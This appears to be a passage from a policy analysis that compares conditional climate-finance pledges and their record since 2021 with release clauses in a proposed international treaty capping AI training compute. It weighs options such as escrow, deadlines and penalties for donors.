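The United States withdrew from all three partnerships early in 2025. It had pledged about $1.06 billion to South Africa, made up of $1 billion in possible commercial investment and $56 million in grants, and more than $3 billion to Indonesia and Vietnam together, mostly as commercial loans. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, according to IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*.

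The three countries could have reduced their commitments when the United States withdrew, had they treated them as strictly conditional, but none left its partnership or dropped its headline targets. The other donors stayed, and Germany replaced the United States as joint leader of the Indonesian group. Because other donors had added to their pledges since 2021, South Africa still had $12.8 billion in pledges, down from $13.8 billion. In April 2025 Vietnam revised its power plan to allow about 31 gigawatts of coal in 2030, slightly above the limit in its deal, but it did so mainly to meet fast-growing demand.

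The American withdrawal is a weak test of the condition, because the United States had promised less than a tenth of the money and very little of it as grants. The recipients had more to gain by keeping the remaining donors than by punishing the one that left. The delays in South Africa and the gaps in Indonesia's plan also began before the withdrawal, so neither country's difficulties can be blamed mainly on the United States.

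### How the public reacts to conditional pledges

A conditional pledge might persuade voters in rich countries to support more climate finance by showing them what their money would buy. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) tested this idea in three experiments. They surveyed more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries, including the United States, Germany, India, China and Indonesia, with over 1,000 in each. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

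In one experiment, respondents read about a foreign country's invented pledge, then said how much their own country should cut emissions. The pledge was conditional or unconditional, and more or less ambitious than what the respondent already wanted. Conditional pledges had no detectable effect. Unconditional pledges slightly raised the cuts respondents wanted at home, but only if the pledge went beyond what they had wanted before.

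In another experiment, Aklin and colleagues asked people to choose which of two poorer countries should receive money and technology, and varied what each country had promised. People were usually less willing to support a country that combined a low unconditional pledge with a conditional one than a country that made an entirely unconditional pledge at the same level. Conditional pledges won support only when the country also promised a great deal unconditionally, which few countries do now. The researchers suggest that people take a largely conditional pledge as a sign that a country is not serious.

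The third experiment asked about pledges by the respondent's own country. People in most countries preferred unconditional action up to the level needed to prevent dangerous warming, and wanted conditions only on cuts beyond that. This was true even in middle-income countries that receive a lot of climate finance. Public demand evidently was not the reason their governments' pledges were largely conditional.

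If these reactions carry over to real decisions, a country that keeps its unconditional target low to be paid for the rest may receive less, which would limit the gains from strategic pledging. But finance ministries and parliaments decide on climate finance, and they may care more about trade, security or former colonial ties than about how a pledge is worded. The respondents also chose between invented countries and spent none of their own money.

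### Whether paying for conditional cuts is good value

A donor could also decline to pay and make the same cuts at home. Marginson (2025), in *Is the New Collective Quantitative Goal for Climate Finance a Good Deal*, compared this with paying, using a model that simulates how changes in one part of the world economy affect prices, incomes and investment elsewhere. Marginson first estimated each country's emissions in 2030 with and without its conditional cuts. In one scenario, developed countries provided an extra $1 trillion a year by 2035 and developing countries carried out the conditional parts of their plans. In the other, donors kept the money and cut their own emissions by as much as the conditional cuts would have.

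Paying developing countries to cut emissions was clearly better than having rich countries make the cuts themselves. Incomes rose by up to 1% in 2030 in the developing countries that received the money. When rich countries made the cuts, incomes fell in almost every region, by as much as 2.7%, and global investment was 3.5% lower. Some countries that contributed nothing were also worse off. Even with the conditional cuts included, world emissions rose until the end of the decade.

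The result depends on the assumption that the money buys all of the conditional cuts and that none would happen without it. India's power target is a reason to doubt this. If a third of the cuts would have happened anyway, donors would be paying for all of the cuts but causing only two-thirds of them. The model also leaves out emissions from land and forests, although protecting forests is a large part of what countries such as Indonesia offer.

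Inconsistent emissions data are a further problem. Marginson found published figures for China's 2017 emissions that ranged from 11.9 to 13.4 billion tonnes. That gap of 1.5 billion tonnes is about as large as all the emissions cuts the conditional pledges would add in 2035.

### Inability, delay and conditions that made no difference

Suppose a country promises to cut emissions by 10 million tonnes on its own and by 20 million with support. No support arrives, and it cuts 10 million. It may have been unable to pay for the rest, it may have been able to pay but waited in case a donor offered, or it may never have intended to cut more than 10 million, even with support. The cut is the same in all three cases, so a missed conditional target is very little evidence of why the country missed it.

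What the country would do in other circumstances is more revealing.

| Explanation | Donors have not paid yet | Donors pay | Donors rule out ever paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country cannot afford the extra cut | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| It can afford the cut but is waiting for money | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| It would make the cut in any case | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| It would not make the cut even if paid | 10 | 10 | 10 |

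A country that cannot act without finance and one that could but is delaying will both act once paid, so payment does not show whether a country was unable to act or was delaying. Only a donor's final refusal would show this, and donors rarely refuse explicitly. They usually promise to try harder, which gives a government that is waiting for finance a reason to keep waiting.

A country that can pay will act once it gives up hope of outside finance if the measure is worthwhile for the country itself, such as cheap solar power or repairs to a leaking gas network. But a country that would lose by acting alone has no reason to go ahead, even if it can afford to. Ecuador's decision to drill in 2013 is probably an example.

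On this evidence, China's 2020 target and India's power target are the clearest cases of a condition that made no difference. Indonesia seems to have kept Cirebon-1 open because the government did not want to close it even with help, although better terms might have changed its mind. South Africa's coal plants do not fit any row well, because an electricity shortage stopped the closures and money could not have fixed the shortage quickly.

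Poor countries with heavy debts are the most likely to have been truly unable to meet their targets without outside finance. In its first plan, Zambia asked for $35 billion of the $50 billion the plan would cost, and in 2020 it defaulted on its foreign debt. A government in that position could not have borrowed to build solar farms, even ones that would pay for themselves within a few years. Zambia would probably have missed its conditional target however the target was worded.

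Strategic delay is the hardest to find. A government that is waiting for someone else to pay has no reason to admit it, and can say it is unable to act. The best clue is whether it has looked for the money. A country that has costed a project, applied to several funds and been turned down has a much better claim to be unable than one that has never named a sum. Of the 15 early plans from the latest round that mentioned a need for support, eight gave no figure. Most of those governments may lack the staff to cost their plans, but without figures it is difficult to tell them from governments that are delaying.

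By November 2026 governments had submitted 140 of the first round of progress reports under the Paris Agreement, according to the UNFCCC draft. If developing countries' reports matched each payment they received to a measure, researchers could compare similar measures that did and did not receive money. The fall in donors' pledges in 2026 may make that comparison possible sooner, because many countries will have to decide whether to go ahead with measures they had expected others to fund.

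## What the record implies for an AI agreement

Some researchers want governments to limit AI development until they can be confident that more powerful systems will be safe. They usually propose a cap on training, the process in which specialised chips run for weeks or months to produce a new AI model. The most capable models need thousands of these chips, which inspectors could find and count. As with the limits on CFCs, states outside the agreement could keep doing what its members had given up, and many states will want something in return for joining.

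### Proposals so far

Several proposals for AI use the environmental treaties' funds and institutions as models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the Montreal Protocol's financial help and technology transfer made cooperation attractive to developing countries, and suggests that AI governance could use similar arrangements. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, modelled on the Global Environment Facility. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD (2025), suggests a hub for AI skills and technology transfer modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network.

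Developing countries and the UN have meanwhile asked for money. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in its series held in the Global South (South Centre, *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, 2026). There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries use AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, and Guterres put the target at less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (Daily Tribune, 2026). He presented the fund as a way to spread AI, not to pay states for restraint.

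In July, two coalitions of civil society groups asked that international cooperation on AI follow the climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", Third World Network reported. At the UN in September, developing countries called for a greater role in shaping AI rules, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Some money may come sooner through the "AI 10 Billion Initiative", which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were moving from launch to delivery in October (UNDP, 2026).

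Other proposals do connect benefits with limits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest that states could get access to AI's benefits on condition that they join international safety efforts. They compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared resources as an extra incentive for states that do not lead in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states that comply with safeguards could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine shared economic gains and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

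Dennis and colleagues' suggestion and the chips agreement both involve conditions set by donors. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, comes closer to a two-way bargain. It cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which paired restrictions with a promise to share nuclear technology for peaceful use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Members must keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, and they may buy chips that non-members may not. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, makes the main decisions.

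None of the draft's articles on training, chips, disputes or withdrawal makes a member's duties depend on receiving money, chips or access to models. A member can raise a dispute, and the state it complains about must answer within five days, but the Executive Council decides what happens next. A member may leave after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, so leaving would not free it to train models.

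The draft offers chips only to members, much as the Montreal Protocol banned trade with non-members. That ban and the Multilateral Fund probably did more to win members than the release procedure, which suggests by analogy that an AI agreement could attract many states without a release. But Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical of promised benefits, since only a handful of rich countries have met the UN's target for foreign aid. They think benefit sharing will probably need a way to hold providers to their commitments. Making recipients' obligations depend on receiving the benefits would be one way to do this.

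### A state that receives 60% of its support

Suppose a middle-income state accepts the cap of 10²⁴ operations and agrees to register its chips. In return, donors promise it $100 million a year in cash, computing time and access to advanced models. In the first year they deliver $60 million worth.

The state owns 1,600 advanced chips, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 such chips would take two years to reach the cap. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 1,600 would reach it in about a week and could complete a run ten times the size of the cap in 73 days. How each kind of clause would apply to this state is inferred from the wording of the three treaties.

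| Drafting option | What the state may do next | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and collective decision, as in the Montreal Protocol | Report the shortfall and ask for money, time or a looser limit; the cap still binds it, but the non-compliance procedure pauses | The parties, with majorities of both donors and recipients | Up to a year if they meet annually |
| Open clause, as in Article 4.7 of the climate convention | Claim that it owes less restraint, and start a larger run | Nobody; each side makes its own claim | The state can act at once, and the dispute may never end |
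| Two-part pledge, as under the Paris Agreement | Abandon the conditional part and keep to the looser limit it promised regardless | The state, under the terms of its own pledge | The state can act at once; its next pledge may be five years away |

The Montreal-style procedure is the most orderly option, but its pause in non-compliance proceedings would be dangerous. A state that gave notice just after an annual meeting would have time for five of the 73-day runs before the next meeting. Even if inspectors saw every run, the other parties could not start the non-compliance procedure during that time. An AI version should therefore keep the cap enforceable while the parties consider the state's complaint. More frequent meetings alone would not be enough, because a state with 16,000 chips could finish the same run in about a week.

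The Montreal Protocol's test of inability also fits an AI agreement poorly, because a government needs no money to refrain from training a model, whereas a refrigerator factory needs money to install new equipment. Under the Protocol's wording, the state would have to declare that the missing $40 million had left it unable to comply. That could be true of its duty to register chips or to police private companies, but hardly of its own duty to stay below the cap. For missing support to excuse a larger training run, the clause would have to depend only on whether the donors had paid. Such a clause would come closer to making the obligation truly conditional on finance than anything in the ozone treaty.

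The procedure would also change if the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft ran it. The United States and China would probably be among the main providers of support, and they would judge the complaint without a vote from any recipient.

Under an open clause, the parties could disagree about how far a state must comply with a training cap if it receives 60% of its support. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and the state would otherwise have trained a model with 10²⁵. The state could claim that it owes only 60% of the reduction of 9 × 10²⁴, which would let it use 4.6 × 10²⁴. A donor could reply that AI capabilities depend on the factor by which computing power grows, so the state should go 60% of the way from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ on a logarithmic scale. This gives a limit of about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Both limits are more than double the cap.

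A proportional release makes some sense for CFCs, because each extra tonne of a given chemical does roughly the same damage. It makes much less sense if the danger begins at a particular level of capability. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much computing it would take to reach that level. The state might get nearly halfway back to its original plan without harm, or it might already have reached the dangerous level by then.

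Vague wording could also lead to conflict. Disagreement over Article 4.7 has caused complaints and difficult negotiations, but Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement allows members to sabotage or attack facilities as a last resort if they have credible evidence of prohibited development. Other members might treat a state's training run as a threat to everyone's survival even if that state had relied in good faith on a vague clause.

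With the two-part pledge, other states at least know in advance how far the pledging state may go. A state might promise to keep training runs below 10²⁵ operations whatever support it receives, and below 10²⁴ if it receives full support. If it received only 60% of that support, it could train up to the higher limit without breaking its pledge. If models of that size are safe, the conditional limit only added a margin of safety. If they are not, the unconditional limit was too weak from the start, and states would have the same reason to keep it weak as they have with climate pledges.

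*AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, recommends the 2015 agreement as a model for AI and stresses verification. Suppose a state pledged to keep to a lower limit on computing if it received support, and only 60% of that support arrived. Inspectors could verify how much computing the state had used, but they could not determine whether the lower limit applied unless the pledge specified how much support was required.

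### Where the comparison weakens

A country that phases out CFCs two years late adds to the damage, but it can offset some of it with faster cuts afterwards. A training run, however, leaves behind a finished model that people can copy and keep. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the exponential pace of AI development. Finke therefore favors restrictions from the start, whereas the 1985 ozone convention began with research and left binding limits for later.

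Suppose 50 members each have a release and an independent 2% chance of using it in a given year. An ozone treaty with members of equal size would lose an average of one-fiftieth of their restraint. Under an AI agreement, the more important figure is the chance that at least one member uses its release that year, which is about 64%. Scher and colleagues think a single breakout to superintelligence anywhere would be unacceptable.

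The 64% figure assumes that the states decide independently, but a budget cut in one large donor country could release many of them from their obligations at once. The chance that at least one state used the release in a given year would then be lower, but there would be more states to worry about when it happened. Most of the 50 states would also lack the chips or the experts to train a dangerous model soon.

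The states that matter most for a training cap, the United States and China, do not need a development fund. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, the next closest state. The ozone fund could pay the countries whose restraint mattered most, chiefly India and China. For AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the lagging state may have to offer the leader concessions to bring it into a treaty. Money may not compensate either state for lost strategic power.

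Poorer states could become more important to an AI agreement later. Scher and colleagues report that better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²², which 16 of the chips in the example could complete in a month. Their draft would restrict research to stop this trend. If the restrictions failed, an agreement would need almost every country to cooperate, and it would be harder to avoid paying for wide membership.

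Recipients of AI support would also be more vulnerable to a cutoff than recipients of ozone funding. A factory that has switched to a new refrigerant can keep using it after donors stop paying, but a provider can cut off access to a model at once. Dennis and colleagues warn that states might come to rely on foreign models and then be threatened with losing access if they refuse to adopt certain policies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries as already dependent on technologies that they "neither develop nor fully control". Richer countries worry about this too, and ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7, includes a proposal on continuity of access. Recipients therefore have more reason to ask that their obligations depend on continued support, but donors have less need to trust recipients, because donors can cut off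 a state that cheats.

It would also be harder to agree that a state had received 60% of its support. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary of the panel's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A donor might count access to a model that works poorly in the recipient's language as full delivery, while the recipient counted it as half. Similarly, if donors promised $40 million worth of model access and the price halved, they could supply the original quantity for $20 million and say they had kept their promise. If market prices fall far enough, a state may not need the agreement to get access. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that markets have already spread some consumer AI widely.

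### Wide membership or a firm cap

Dennis and colleagues expect benefit sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. They do not apply this to a clause releasing developing countries from their obligations when support falls short, but it suggests a problem with one. Donors would be most likely to hold back support when AI was most powerful, so the release would take effect at the same time. The ozone treaty had no such link between late payments and greater danger.

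A defender of the release can answer that a state outside the agreement is free to train every year, not just when donors fail to pay. An example with invented figures shows how much depends on when donors default. Suppose one year in five is critical because a dangerous model is within reach. An unrestrained state has a 30% chance of training one in a critical year and a 5% chance in any other, for an average of 10% a year. Donors default one year in five, and members with a release are unrestrained in those years. Members without a release always comply.

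| | Average yearly chance that a state trains a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Outside the agreement | 10% |
| Member with a release, donors default at random | 2% |
| Member with a release, donors default in the critical years | 6% |
| Member without a release | 0% |

If every state would join with a release and donors default at random times, offering the release lowers the average danger when more than 20% of states would otherwise stay out. If donors default in the critical years, that threshold rises to 60%. The case for a release is weaker still for states that could not train a dangerous model anyway, because keeping them in the agreement gains little.

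### Partial remedies

Drafters do not have to choose between a full release and none. The possibilities that follow are inference from the ozone and climate record.

A release could cover duties that cost money, but not the cap. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each member must register its large chip clusters within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. A poor state might miss these deadlines because it could not pay the staff. The climate convention already lets a developing country delay its first report until it receives finance. A long delay would be risky in an AI agreement, because other members cannot check compliance with the cap without knowing where the chips are. If support fell short, the agreement could have international inspectors do the work at the donors' expense.

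Donors could also pay in advance by putting one year's support, $100 million, into an escrow account, which a neutral trustee holds and pays out under agreed rules. If they then delivered only 60% of each year's support, the account could cover the missing $40 million a year for two and a half years. If they stopped paying altogether, it would last one year, the longest the state might have to wait for an annual meeting. The trustee should pay automatically while inspectors confirm that the state is below the cap, because otherwise a donor could block the money by disputing the state's compliance. Deposits for 30 such states would total $3 billion, as much as Guterres has requested for the whole global fund.

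Escrow works less well for access to models. Donors could deposit a copy of a model, but if the state cheated after the trustee handed it over, they would have little chance of getting it back. It would be safer to use the deposited cash to buy access from another provider, if the state could find one. Chatham House describes the choice as between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that users can download. A downloaded model protects the state from a sudden cut-off, though it may fall behind newer ones.

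Deadlines should depend on how fast a state could do harm. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. The notice is meant to give members time to respond if a state outside the agreement catches up, not to deal with missing support. But the same approach suggests that the parties should decide on a complaint within weeks, and that any permission to exceed a limit should start only after their decision.

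If the cap stays in force, the state still needs a remedy for the $40 million it did not receive. Donors could owe interest on the unpaid amount, or lose their votes until they paid, as UN members can when they fall two years behind on their contributions. The parties could also let the state train larger models for narrow purposes such as medicine, for which Scher and colleagues' draft already allows exceptions. These penalties and concessions would give recipients less leverage than a threat to break the cap, but they would not endanger other states that had kept their promises.
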